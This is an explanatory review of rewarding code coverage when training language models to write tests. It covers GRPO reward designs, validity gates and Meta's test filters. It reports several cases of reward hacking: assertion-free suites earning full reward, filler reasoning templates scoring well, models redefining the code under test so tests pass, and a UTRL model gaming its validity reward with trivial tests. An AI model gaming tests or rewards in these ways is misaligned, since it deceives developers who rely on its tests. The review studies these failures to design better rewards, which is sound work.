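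Anyone checking a proxy reward against its true objective faces the same problem. If designers compare coverage with a small set of known faults, poor agreement may mean that coverage is a bad proxy or that the set is too small. Splitting the faults in half and comparing the scores from each half would help show which. On FuzzBench, a researcher who saw only the 0.63 might have blamed coverage, but two bug counts agreed even less with each other.

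### Errors in the coverage figures

If an error in measuring coverage favoured the same fuzzer on every program, it would make the coverage rankings more consistent but less accurate.

Small errors matter most when fuzzers have similar coverage, because a small error could reverse their ranking. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, ran nine fuzzers for 72 hours on 18 programs. On the programs they describe in detail, most fuzzers' coverage levelled off early and at similar values, while some kept finding bugs. The researchers conclude that coverage is a poor way to tell fuzzers apart. Madadi and colleagues' results show that rankings based on small differences can still be consistent.

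Also in 2026, *The Things That Count*, by Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, examined how FuzzBench collects coverage and found possible errors at every stage. One arises because the measuring tool calculates some branch counts by subtraction. To find how often a program skipped an "if" block, it subtracts the number of times the block ran from the number of times the program checked the condition. In the database SQLite, some counts were lost when several threads updated the same counters at once, so the subtraction gave −1, which the computer stored as about 18 quintillion. An error like this can mark a branch as covered when no input has taken it.

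Another problem changed which fuzzer came first. HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, makes heavy use of templates, pieces of source code that the compiler turns into several versions. FuzzBench's standard summary combines these versions, and by that count the fuzzer LibAFL led AFL++ by a median of 11,073 branches to 10,920 over ten runs. When Holl and colleagues counted each version separately, the medians were 21,044 for AFL++ and 21,042.5 for LibAFL, which is effectively a tie but erases LibAFL's lead. These results are preliminary and cover three of FuzzBench's 23 programs. Holl and colleagues plan to test the rest and to check whether such errors could have changed the rankings in published studies.

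A bug can also inflate coverage. In *FirmReBugger*, Duong, Chesser and colleagues (2026) studied fuzzers for firmware, the software built into devices, which often lacks the protections that stop a faulty program from running out of control. An input that triggers a memory bug can overwrite the address of the code due to run next, sending the program into code it could not otherwise reach. In one test on a thermostat's firmware, more than 35% of the coverage disappeared once the researchers fixed a single bug.

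## What do models learn when their tests are rewarded for coverage?

A fuzzer usually uses coverage to decide which inputs to keep, while reinforcement learning uses it to change the model that writes the tests. In each round of training, the model writes several test suites for a function. A sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, runs them and measures their coverage, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to write more suites like the high-scoring ones. The next round starts from the adjusted model, so small preferences can build up.

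Researchers have rewarded coverage for several years. *PyTester* (2024) describes a model that writes Python tests from a description of a function, with a reward based on correct syntax, whether the tests run, and coverage. For TestCTRL, Zhang, Hu and Xia used a second language model to predict coverage and trained on its predictions, so the reward was an estimate of coverage, which is itself a proxy for test quality. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends basing rewards for test generation mainly on the results of running the tests, with coverage as a supplement.

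### Comparing attempts at the same function

Several recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A coverage figure means little on its own, because full coverage may be easy for one function and impossible for another. GRPO therefore has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. If attempt i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

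A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative advantages less likely, within limits on how far each update can move the model.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at testing the discount function from earlier, and the reward is branch coverage. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.41:

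| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Suite A: calls with 50 and 200, asserts nothing | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Suite B: the same calls, asserts 50 and 180 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Calls with 50 only, asserts 50 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Code that doesn't run | 0 | −1.51 |

Suites A and B have the same advantage, so training doesn't push the model to write correct assertions or to drop them. If all four attempts had the same coverage, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this function. That would happen often with models that already reach nearly full coverage.

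### The reward in CVeDRL

In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters, to write tests for Python functions. They wanted a verifier, a model whose tests pick out the correct program from many candidates. The training functions came from a dataset of solutions selected for correctness, so a failed assertion counted as a mistake in the test.

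Their basic reward starts with a syntax term, which is +1 if the response ends in a code block with a proper test class and −1 otherwise. A badly formed response receives only the −1. For a well-formed one, the scoring program runs the tests and adds −2 for a crash, −1.5 for a failed assertion, or the branch coverage c (from 0 to 1) if every test passes.

Shi and colleagues report that the model trained on this reward favoured ordinary cases and overlooked many boundary conditions. They attribute this to diminishing rewards at high coverage, but the reward is linear, so each extra point of coverage earns the same amount. The risk of adding a failing test may be a better explanation. If a passing suite has 90% coverage and one more test would bring it to 100%, the total reward is 1.9 without the test, 2 if the test is added and passes, and −0.5 if it is added and fails. Adding it raises the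 average reward only if the model has more than a 96% chance of predicting the right output.

The researchers made two changes. They replaced c with a curve,

g(c) = (exp(a·c) − 1) / (exp(a) − 1),

where a larger value of a makes the curve steeper near full coverage. They don't give the value they used. With a = 3, coverage of 0.5 earns 0.18 and coverage of 0.9 earns 0.73, so the last tenth of coverage is worth more than the first half.

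They also added a difficulty score D, from 0 to 1, calculated from the function's source code before any test runs. It is the geometric mean of two measures. One reflects the number and variety of operators and operands, and the other how hard the code would be to maintain. Passing tests earn more on difficult functions, and failed assertions cost less. With both changes, the totals are:

| Result | Basic reward | Final reward |
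|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | −1 | −1 |
| Crash | −1 | −1 |
| Failed assertion | −0.5 | D − 1 |
| All tests pass | 1 + c | 1 + (1 + D)·g(c) |

For a function with D = 0.5, the extra test in the example above is now worth adding if it has more than an 86% chance of passing. The curve also favours variable coverage. A model that always reaches 70% coverage and one that alternates between 40% and 100% get the same average reward under the linear scheme, but on the curve with a = 3, the steady model averages 0.38 and the variable one 0.56.

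But g rises with c, so of two passing suites for the same function, the one with higher coverage still scores higher. The curve can strengthen the incentive to cover the last few branches, but it can't reward an assertion that doesn't raise coverage. Suite A still gets the maximum reward, and adding a call with 100 wouldn't increase the reward because it takes the same branch as the call with 50.

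GRPO's normalisation may remove even the curve's effect on incentives. The training settings listed by Shi and colleagues include only two attempts per function. With two unequal rewards, the formula above always gives advantages of +1 and −1, whatever the gap between them. Two passing suites with coverage of 0.5 and 0.9 therefore produce the same update under either reward. The difficulty score also cancels out, except that a failed assertion and a crash earn equal rewards when D is exactly 0.

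### What changed in training

On those settings, the two changes should have made almost no difference. Yet Shi and colleagues found large differences when they left out parts of the reward. They tested each version on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two collections of short Python problems. In each cell, the first figure is for MBPP+ and the second for HumanEval+:

| Parts included | Tests that pass on correct code (%) | Branch coverage (%) | Assertions per suite |
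|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 51.5 / 42.0 | 85.1 / 92.4 | 3.23 / 3.17 |
| Syntax | 69.5 / 68.1 | 89.8 / 94.8 | 3.75 / 3.64 |
| Syntax and difficulty | 80.0 / 84.1 | 92.1 / 94.6 | 3.47 / 3.88 |
| Syntax and curve | 71.4 / 79.2 | 96.8 / 97.4 | 3.08 / 2.75 |
| All three | 83.7 / 85.9 | 97.4 / 97.5 | 3.13 / 2.41 |

If the listed settings are right, something other than the published formulas must explain these gains. The versions without the curve may have had no coverage reward, or the runs may have differed by chance, since the researchers don't report repeating them.

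Coverage rose and the number of assertions fell in all four comparisons that differ only in the curve. Shi and colleagues see the shorter suites as an advantage. They suggest that the model writes the fewest assertions that satisfy the coverage goal because extra cases increase the risk of a failed assertion. The reward does create this pressure, since an assertion that adds no coverage can't raise the reward and a wrong one loses the suite its entire coverage reward. The risk was large for Qwen3-0.6B, which before training predicted the wrong output in 45% of its tests on HumanEval+.

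Removing duplicate assertions does no harm, but an assertion that adds no coverage isn't necessarily a duplicate. When Chen and colleagues cut suites down to the tests needed for coverage, the suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect faults.

Shi and colleagues report no mutation scores, but their evaluation of the finished verifier depends partly on fault detection. Another model wrote 100 candidate programs for each problem, the verifier wrote 100 test suites, and the researchers chose the program that passed the most suites. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when Llama3-8B wrote the candidates. LiveCodeBench is a harder set of problems, and CodeRM-8B is a larger verifier trained on example tests, without reinforcement learning:

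| Benchmark | No verifier | Untrained Qwen3-0.6B | CVeDRL | CodeRM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 53.4 | 55.8 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| MBPP+ | 49.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.7 | 12.5 | 16.8 | 15.2 |

Training clearly made the model's tests better at separating correct programs from incorrect ones, but this doesn't show that the coverage reward was responsible. The share of HumanEval+ tests that passed on correct code also rose, from 34% to 86%, and fewer wrong assertions would improve the vote even if coverage stayed the same. The researchers didn't repeat this evaluation with parts of the reward removed. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, points out that rewarding one property of tests doesn't show that another has improved.

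The comparison with CodeRM-8B also suggests that coverage and pass rates don't fully measure test quality. Only 33% of CodeRM-8B's HumanEval+ tests passed on correct code, and its coverage was almost the same as CVeDRL's, yet it chose solutions equally well. It wrote three times as many assertions, which may have made up for its errors. But CVeDRL had a clear advantage on HumanEval+ when each verifier wrote only five suites.

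Shi and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for rewarding coverage. Let p be the probability that a test's assertion is valid, and let c be the test's coverage. A correct program passes the test with probability p, and they estimate that an incorrect one passes with probability 1 − pc. Passing is evidence of correctness if p > 1/(1 + c), so assertions can be less reliable when coverage is higher. But the estimate assumes that a valid assertion always reveals a fault on any path the test covers. Suite B has valid assertions and full coverage, so the formula gives the faulty discount function zero probability of passing, yet the function passes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are limited in distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, and suggest using mutants in future work.

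In *TestDecision*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did count bugs. Their model writes one test at a time and earns a reward for the coverage each test adds, with a penalty for tests that don't run. Because coverage has diminishing returns, always choosing the test that adds the most coverage is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest coverage possible with the same number of tests. The guarantee does not extend to finding bugs that need a second test of the same branch.

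The trained models found 58% to 95% more bugs than the untrained ones, but the share of their tests that ran successfully was also four to nearly seven times as high. In a pilot study, only 9% to 18% of the untrained models' tests ran successfully when the models wrote a whole suite at once. Much of the increase in bugs found could therefore come from more tests running successfully.

### Testbenches for hardware

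Engineers test a chip design by simulating it with a testbench, a program that supplies inputs. A separate reference model can calculate the correct outputs. Like a fuzzer, a language model that writes only the inputs can't gain coverage by leaving out checks.

Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026), in *CovR*, trained two models to write such testbenches. They started with 16,514 worked examples and then used GRPO with eight attempts per design. The reward was

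R = F × (0.02 + K × (0.13 + 0.85c)),

where F is 1 if the format is right, K is 1 if the testbench compiles and runs, and c is coverage averaged over several types. (F and K are otherwise 0.) A correctly formatted testbench that fails to run earns 0.02, one that runs but covers nothing earns 0.15, and one with full coverage earns 1.

The table gives the results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without feedback from the simulator. The first figure in each cell is for 203 designs from VerilogEval and RTLLM, and the second is for 83 harder ones from a benchmark called CVDP. Failed runs count as zero coverage:

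| Stage | Testbenches that ran (%) | Average coverage (%) | Best coverage in ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 / 51.4 | 67.3 / 41.6 | 89.5 / 71.5 |
| After worked examples | 84.5 / 69.0 | 78.3 / 61.1 | 92.9 / 86.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.5 / 80.5 | 88.5 / 73.0 | 93.6 / 87.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised average coverage by 10 points on the first set and 12 on the second, mostly because more testbenches ran. Among those that ran, average coverage rose only from 93% to 96% and from 89% to 91%. The best result in ten attempts hardly changed. The model seems to have learned to reliably write the kind of testbench it could already write occasionally.

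Abdelatty and colleagues also measured fault detection separately from coverage. They replaced the input generators in two existing verification systems with the trained model, now given simulator feedback, and made ten mutants of each design. Average coverage rose by 19 points, but the share of cases in which the system caught all ten mutants rose by only 1.2 points. On the first set of 203 designs, the number of designs with all ten mutants caught rose from 14 to 19 for the first system and from 58 to 65 for the second. On the 83 CVDP designs, it fell from 1 to 0 for the first system and stayed at 1 for the second.

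The extra coverage may have been useful despite the small rise. The measure requires catching all ten mutants, so a system that improved from five to nine would show no gain. The comparison also replaces one whole input generator with another, so it can't isolate the effect of the coverage reward.

The extra coverage also lowered the share of set-ups that passed when the design had no bugs, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Abdelatty and colleagues conclude that the new inputs exposed mistakes in the reference models, which a language model had also written. They show one such case, involving a 16-bit register.

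*CHORUS* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that a coverage reward can correct. A testbench for an image filter kept switching off an input signal between pixels, which reset the filter's counter. The testbench compiled and ran, but the filter never received enough pixels to calculate anything, and the missing coverage revealed the problem. Training with a reward of 1 plus coverage for valid runs and 0 for the rest raised the share of first drafts that met their coverage targets from 51% to 75%.

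Models with similar overall coverage can also have different abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with the same reward from different starting points. After revisions with simulator feedback, their success rates were within 1.2 points of each other. One model met the target for an image filter in all five trials, but in two trials on a serial converter it left out the converter itself. Another fully covered the converter every time but never met the target for the filter.

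### Has anyone observed models gaming coverage?

Designers of these systems often guard against gaming. *Ockhamareto* gives coverage no weight, partly because tests can earn it with assertions such as "f(x) is not None" that check nothing useful. A model card on FriendliAI describes a reward that gives credit for coverage only if the test calls the method under test and contains an assertion. These precautions don't show that gaming occurred. No published study seems to have trained a model on coverage and then counted how many of its tests had trivial assertions or none.

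The closest observation to gaming is the fall in assertions in CVeDRL. This could be mild gaming or the harmless removal of duplicates, and the paper cannot distinguish them because it counts assertions without assessing how much they check. The average stayed above two assertions per suite, although the reward did not require any. This may be because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the model's attempts, and a model trained on ordinary test code may rarely omit assertions altogether.

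*Ockhamareto* reports that its baseline model's coverage rose during training while fault detection fell, even though the model earned nothing for coverage. It was rewarded for killing mutants and for tests that passed on correct code. On a set of programming contest problems, GRPO training raised statement coverage from 24.5% to 25.7%, while the share of incorrect human solutions that the tests caught fell from 11.6% to 10.0%. On tests for real Python projects, coverage rose from 18.6% to 22.9% and the mutation score fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. The model wasn't gaming coverage, but anyone tracking only coverage would have thought its tests had improved.

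A simple check could detect the crudest gaming. *SimHack* (2026) studies models that can earn rewards by passing tests they wrote themselves. It counts a test as harmful if the test accepts a placeholder program that always returns 0. For the discount function, this check would flag suite A and any suite that only asserts that the result is not None, but not suite B.

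## How much exploitation does a validity check prevent?

Designers can build a check of this kind into the reward, so that a suite earns nothing for its coverage unless it passes. The result is a validity gate. If V is 1 when a suite passes the check and 0 when it fails, and c is the suite's coverage, the gated reward is

R = V × c.

A weighted sum instead treats validity as one more way to earn points:

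R = wV + (1 − w)c.

Suppose the check is whether every test passes on a correct program, and its weight w is 0.3. One suite runs 95% of the code but contains wrong assertions, so it fails the check. Another passes but covers only 50%. The broken suite scores 0.665 and the valid one 0.65 under the weighted sum, compared with 0 and 0.5 under the gate.

The sum scores a broken suite above a valid one whenever its lead in coverage exceeds w/(1 − w), which is 0.43 here. A designer can prevent this by setting w to 0.5 or more, because no lead can exceed 1. But the sum would still reward broken suites for coverage, so if every attempt in a GRPO group were broken, training would push the model towards the one with the highest coverage. Under the gate, they would all score zero and the model would learn nothing from that group.

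Masud and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for software commonly uses fixed weighted sums as rewards. They advise against sums in which a proxy score can make up for failed execution, and recommend applying the proxy only after execution succeeds. They base this advice on a review of published designs, not on an experiment of their own.

### A gate in the reach-and-check model

In the reach-and-check model, maximising coverage (x) leaves no effort for checking (y), so detection (x times y) is zero. If a suite is rewarded for coverage only when y is at least 0.3, the reward is highest at x = 0.7 and y = 0.3. Detection is then 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25.

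With a minimum of g, the writer does exactly g of checking and detection is g(1 − g):

| Minimum checking required | Coverage | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Even a minimum of 0.1 does slightly better than choosing strategies at random, which gives 0.083. But the writer never checks more than the designer requires, and a minimum that is too high does as much harm as one that is too low.

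These results assume that the designer can measure y. A gate that checks only whether the suite runs sets no minimum for y, so the writer still chooses x = 1 and detects nothing. Counting assertions may not help much either. If a trivial assertion counts as much as a real one but takes a tenth of the effort, the writer can meet the minimum of 0.3 by putting 0.03 of its effort into trivial assertions. The other 0.97 goes into coverage, and detection is again zero.

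*On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation*, a 2024 comparison of several models, found that compilation failures alone made 87% of defects undetectable on average. When valid tests missed a defect, 75% of the time it was because no test used the specific input needed to trigger the fault. A check that the suite compiles could help with compilation failures but not with missing inputs.

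### A learned score with and without a gate

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on gating. In its method, SCALF, a model receives a programming problem and an incorrect solution, and must write one test input with its expected output. An attempt succeeds only if the expected output matches that of a correct reference program and the incorrect solution produces a different result on the same input.

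Each condition earns one point, and a badly formatted response loses one. A second trained model also scores three reasoning steps in each attempt from 0 to 1: analysing the bug, designing the test and predicting the output. This process reward is a proxy, since good reasoning matters here only if it leads to a test that exposes the bug.

Gan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in three ways that differed only in which attempts received the process reward. They tested each version on 437 tasks. The first row of the table shows ordinary GRPO training, without a process reward:

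| Attempts that received the process reward | Correct expected output (%) | Both conditions met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 25.2 |
| All | 78.3 | 23.3 |
| Those that met either condition | 80.3 | 24.0 |
| Those that met both | 84.2 | 27.7 |

The process reward helped only with the strictest gate. Without a gate, an attempt that met neither condition could earn almost as much from its reasoning score as another attempt earned for meeting one condition. In one example, the ungated model kept the required headings but wrote only "Logical flaw" as its analysis and left the test design blank. The scoring model had learned from meaningful reasoning and could give high scores to empty templates like this one.

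The differences are small in absolute terms. Of 437 tasks, the fully gated model succeeded on 121, the model without a process reward on 110, and the ungated model on 102. Each success rate has a sampling error of about two percentage points, and the training settings list a single random seed. The advantage of full gating over no gating is therefore fairly convincing, but the evidence that an ungated process reward is worse than none is weak.

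Similarly, when Gan and colleagues combined the step scores into a single number for each attempt, using the lowest score gave a success rate of 26.8%, compared with 24.7% for the average. Taking the lowest score works like a soft gate, because a good step can't make up for a bad one.

A model earns one point for an input that triggers the bug and another for correctly predicting the output, so it can earn the second point alone by choosing an easy input that doesn't trigger the bug. Ordinary GRPO training raised the share of correct outputs from 40% to 82%, but the share of inputs that triggered the bug rose only from 23% to 37%. This is consistent with the model taking the easier point, although predicting outputs may simply be easier to learn. The experiments didn't test awarding points only when an attempt meets both conditions.

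### Penalties for invalid inputs

A milder approach is to subtract points for invalid outputs. Eom, Jeong and Kwon (2024), in *CovRL*, did this for a fuzzer that tests JavaScript engines, the programs that run JavaScript code in web browsers. A language model alters existing JavaScript programs, and the fuzzer runs the results. An altered program earns

- −1 if it has a syntax error, so that the engine can't parse it,
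- −0.5 if it has a semantic error, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist, and
- between 0.5 and 1 if it runs without error, with more for reaching code that few earlier inputs reached.

Every valid input therefore earns at least one point more than any invalid one, however much code the invalid one covers.

The researchers also tried a version with the same two penalties but a different coverage score, equal to the share of all the code found so far that the input reached. The table gives the percentage of inputs with errors in five-hour runs on four engines:

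| Training | V8 | JavaScriptCore | ChakraCore | JerryScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.9 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| Penalties and share of known code | 74.2 | 69.6 | 65.5 | 75.3 |
| Penalties and rarely reached code | 61.5 | 49.6 | 58.4 | 58.6 |

The penalties alone can't explain the improvement in the last row, because the middle row has the same penalties. The improvement may come from a larger gap between the rewards for valid and invalid inputs. Under the middle row's scheme, a valid program that reaches only a small share of the known code earns little more than zero, about half a point more than a program with a semantic error. Under the last row's scheme, the gap is at least a full point.

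With the better reward, about half or more of the inputs still had errors. Neither a penalty nor a gate prevents all invalid outputs. A penalty makes them less likely, and a gate only withholds the reward for them.

Fewer errors also didn't always mean more coverage. Conventional programs are more likely to run, but they are less likely to reach unusual code. As Eom and colleagues trained the model for longer in each cycle, its error rate on V8 kept falling, from 61.5% with one pass over the data to 56.9% with three, but total coverage also fell by about 7%. They think the model began to overfit and produced less varied inputs. They saw a similar trade-off before any training. When they replaced random changes with changes made by a language model called InCoder, errors on V8 dropped from 89% to 49%, but coverage was 12% lower.

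### Meta's filters

The same checks can also filter a model's output after training. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe a tool called TestGen-LLM, which adds tests to classes of tests that engineers have already written. It discards a new test unless the test

1. builds,
2. passes when first run,
3. passes in all of five runs, and
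4. covers at least one line that the existing tests miss.

The third filter runs each test five times to remove flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. This catches the worst ones but not all of them. A test that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of passing all five runs, but one that fails a tenth of the time has a 59% chance.

In a trial on 86 parts of the Instagram app, 75% of the test classes gained at least one new test that built. For 57%, at least one also passed reliably, and for 25%, at least one also added coverage. (The paper's abstract gives these as percentages of test cases, but its detailed results count test classes.) The model had many attempts at each class, so the success rate for a single attempt was much lower. When Meta deployed the tool, about 4% of 32,531 attempts passed every filter.

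Engineers then reviewed the surviving tests and accepted 73% of the tool's improvements overall. In the first two rounds on Instagram, the tool submitted 59 changes, and engineers rejected two of them because the test had no assertion. In one, the model had left a comment that an assertion still needed to be added. The test ran a method that no other test had run, so it passed all the filters, like suite A for the discount function.

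Two cases out of 59 is a low rate, but nobody had trained this model to pass the filters. If the filters had been used as a reward, the tests without assertions would have received the full reward, and training would have made them more common. Alshahwan and colleagues point out that such tests still have some value because they can detect a crash.

The coverage filter would also discard useful tests, because it rejects any test that adds no coverage. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work at the company, which found that about half of the tests that catch simulated bugs add no coverage.

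### When few attempts pass

A model has nothing to learn from if every attempt fails the validity check. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, all n attempts in a GRPO group fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

How often this happens depends on what has to pass. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, a 2026 study, about 59% of the tests that models wrote for individual methods passed. The table uses this figure for a single test, and assumes that the tests in a suite pass or fail independently. The last row uses the 4% success rate from Meta:

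| What an attempt must do | Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| Write one test that passes | 59% | less than 0.1% |
| Write ten tests that all pass | 0.5% | 96% |
| Pass all of Meta's filters | 4% | 72% |

Real failures tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a function will probably get several of its tests wrong. More suites would therefore pass as a whole than the table suggests. A gate on the whole suite still makes learning harder than a gate on each test, because one failing test removes the reward for the whole suite instead of just its own. TestGen-LLM gates each test separately. Its developers switched from judging whole classes to judging individual tests after engineers found four near-identical tests in a single change.

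Another remedy is to give invalid outputs partial credit, but never more than any valid output earns. CovR's reward for hardware testbenches follows this rule. A model can then learn to produce first the right format and next working code, before coverage affects its reward. The weighted sum with w = 0.3 breaks the rule because some broken suites earn more than some valid ones.

Designers can also choose tasks of suitable difficulty. For SCALF, Gan and colleagues had a larger model attempt each task eight times, then discarded the tasks on which it always succeeded or always failed.

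The researchers also found a use for some failed attempts. The full-success gate withholds the process reward from every failed attempt, including those that find an input that triggers the bug but predict the wrong output. For these attempts, the researchers run the reference program to get the correct output. They then show the model this output to see what choices it would make, and train it to make the same choices without the output. Only 8% to 12% of attempts qualified during training, but adding this method to ordinary GRPO, without any process reward, raised the success rate from 25.2% to 28.4%, a slightly larger gain than the gated process reward achieved.

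A tool can return a rejected test to the model and prompt it for a better one, without training the model. *CoverUp* (2024) describes a Python test generator that does this for tests that fail or add no coverage, whereas TestGen-LLM discards them.

### Ways around the gate

Requiring tests to pass can create an incentive to leave out assertions. For the discount function, suites A and B earn the same reward when only coverage counts. Suppose that a suite must also pass to earn the reward, and that a model predicts each expected output correctly with probability 0.9. Suite B has two assertions, so it passes about 81% of the time and earns about 0.81 on average. Suite A has no assertions, so it always passes and earns 1.

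The validity check discourages ambitious tests, as in CVeDRL, because the suite loses its entire coverage reward if one assertion fails. Judging each test separately reduces this risk, as it does the problem of sparse rewards, but tests that assert nothing still have an advantage because they never fail.

Requiring an assertion excludes suite A, and the placeholder check from *SimHack* also excludes suites with only trivial assertions. But suite B passes both checks and still misses the boundary fault.

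Models can also make a test pass by changing what it tests. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* describes cases in which a model responded to compilation or runtime errors by writing new classes or interfaces to override existing ones, instead of correcting the test. A test that supplies its own version of the code can pass even if the real code is broken. These models were not being trained, so this wasn't a learned response to a reward, but requiring tests to pass during training would reinforce it. To prevent this, the scoring program can reject any response that redefines the code under test and measure coverage only on the original files.

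### Tests that fail because the code is wrong

A validity check does the most harm when the program that the tests must pass on contains a fault. A test that exposes the fault will fail, so it earns no reward.

Alshahwan and colleagues kept only the tests that pass, knowing that a failing test might have found a bug. They judged it more likely that the model had written a wrong assertion, and they had no automatic way to tell the two apart. The tests they kept can catch bugs introduced later, but not ones already in the code.

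The discount function shows the effect. The table adds a suite D, which tests the boundary but copies its expected output from the faulty code. The last two columns give the gated reward, first if the suite must pass on the faulty program and then if it must pass on the corrected one:

| Suite | Calls with | Asserts | Reward, faulty program | Reward, corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 200 | nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
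| B | 50 and 200 | 50 and 180 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 50, 100 and 200 | 50, 100 and 180 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only suite C detects the fault, and it is the only one that earns nothing when the faulty program is the reference. Suite D earns the full reward for asserting the wrong answer. When the corrected program is the reference, C earns more than D. But A and B still earn the most, because the validity check on its own doesn't reward finding faults.

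Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, ran tools of this kind, including CoverUp, on faulty human-written code. They found that the tools could reject tests that revealed bugs and keep tests that confirmed the faulty behaviour. Returning failed tests to the model helps when the test is wrong but can do harm when the code is wrong. For example, the easiest way to make suite C pass is to change the expected result from 90 to 100.

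Even without a gate, a model can make this mistake because it has seen the faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied this in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, using the same Java methods and language models as in their comparison of coverage with fault detection. They call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the fixed one, as suite D does. An effective test does the opposite, as suite C does.

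In one example, a Java method should compare two pieces of text by their contents, even if the program stores them as different types of object. The faulty version returns false whenever the types differ. A model given this code wrote a test asserting that "abc" stored as one type does not equal "abc" stored as another.

Across the dataset, showing the models faulty code instead of the fixed version significantly increased the number of misguided tests and reduced the number of effective ones. But most tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code, so an earlier study greatly overstated the problem by counting every test that passed on faulty code as misguided.

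### Finding a better reference

One remedy is to take the expected results from a description of what the code should do. Zhao and colleagues had a model write such a description from the code, leaving out details of how the code works, and then write the tests from the description alone. This reduced misguided tests and substantially increased effective ones. In the text comparison example, the new test correctly asserted that the two objects were equal. Adding the description while leaving the code in the prompt did not help much.

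The technique also produced about as much coverage and as few false alarms as before on code without faults, so a developer can use it without knowing whether there is a bug. But it depends on the model inferring the right intention from faulty code, which the model did for a considerable fraction of the methods but not all.

If the developers have written a specification, there is less to infer about what the code should do. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps a test's inputs and has a model derive the expected result from the task's written description. A gate would still need to check that result, because a model can misread a specification.

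In training, designers can avoid the problem by using faulty programs that have corrected versions. SCALF shows the model a faulty program but scores its expected output against a correct one, so copying the faulty behaviour loses a point. If the program in the prompt is also the reference, as in training on correct solutions, a model can score equally well by predicting what the code does or what it should do. The reward then doesn't favour learning the difference, which matters when the model is later given faulty code.

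Developers testing new code usually have an older version to compare it with, though not a corrected one. Becker and colleagues use the older version to find what they call catching tests, which pass on the code before a change and fail on the code after it. Meta's system asks a language model what a proposed change is meant to do and how it might go wrong. It then creates mutants of the old code with those mistakes, writes tests that kill them, and runs the tests on the new code. This produced at least one catching test for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% for existing methods that write tests for the old code without considering the change.

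A test failure on the new code doesn't prove there is a bug, since the change may have been meant to alter the behaviour the test checks. Becker and colleagues used automatic assessors, some of them language models, to filter out likely false alarms, which reduced human review by about 70%. They then contacted engineers about 41 suspicious results. The engineers confirmed eight as bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 took only a few minutes each to dismiss. As a training reward, test failures on new code would be much noisier than a comparison with a known correct program.

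Comparing versions also can't reveal a fault that both contain, since a correct test for it fails before and after the change. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) considers tests that fail on both versions. Some expose real bugs and others have wrong assertions, and developers may have to discard them all without new techniques for telling them apart.

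## Does rewarding killed mutants work better than rewarding coverage?

Designers can also reward tests for telling a correct program from incorrect ones, which may be mutants or failed attempts by a person or another model. In the reach-and-check model, this rewards detection (x times y) instead of coverage (x) alone.

The main studies of such rewards do not compare training the same model by rewarding coverage with training it by rewarding killed mutants, so their evidence on which works better is indirect.

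### Catching wrong solutions

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describe UTRL, which trains two models against each other. One reads a description of a programming problem and writes tests for it, and the other writes solutions. The scoring program first discards any test that a reference solution fails. The discrimination reward is then the share of the other model's solutions that fail at least one remaining test. If the valid tests catch four of six solutions, the reward is 0.67. (The printed formula has passing and failing the wrong way round, but the text and the worked example are clear.)

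Discarding invalid tests makes them harmless during training. But nobody has a reference solution when the tests are used on new code, so wrong tests would then reject correct programs. Lee and colleagues therefore add a validity reward, and the total is

0.85 × (share of solutions caught) + 0.15 × (valid tests) / max(tests written, 12).

Dividing by 12 keeps the model from earning the full validity reward with only a few tests. When the researchers divided by the number of tests written instead, a single correct test would have earned the full reward. The model gamed this part of its reward and ended up writing only two or three basic tests copied from the problem statement.

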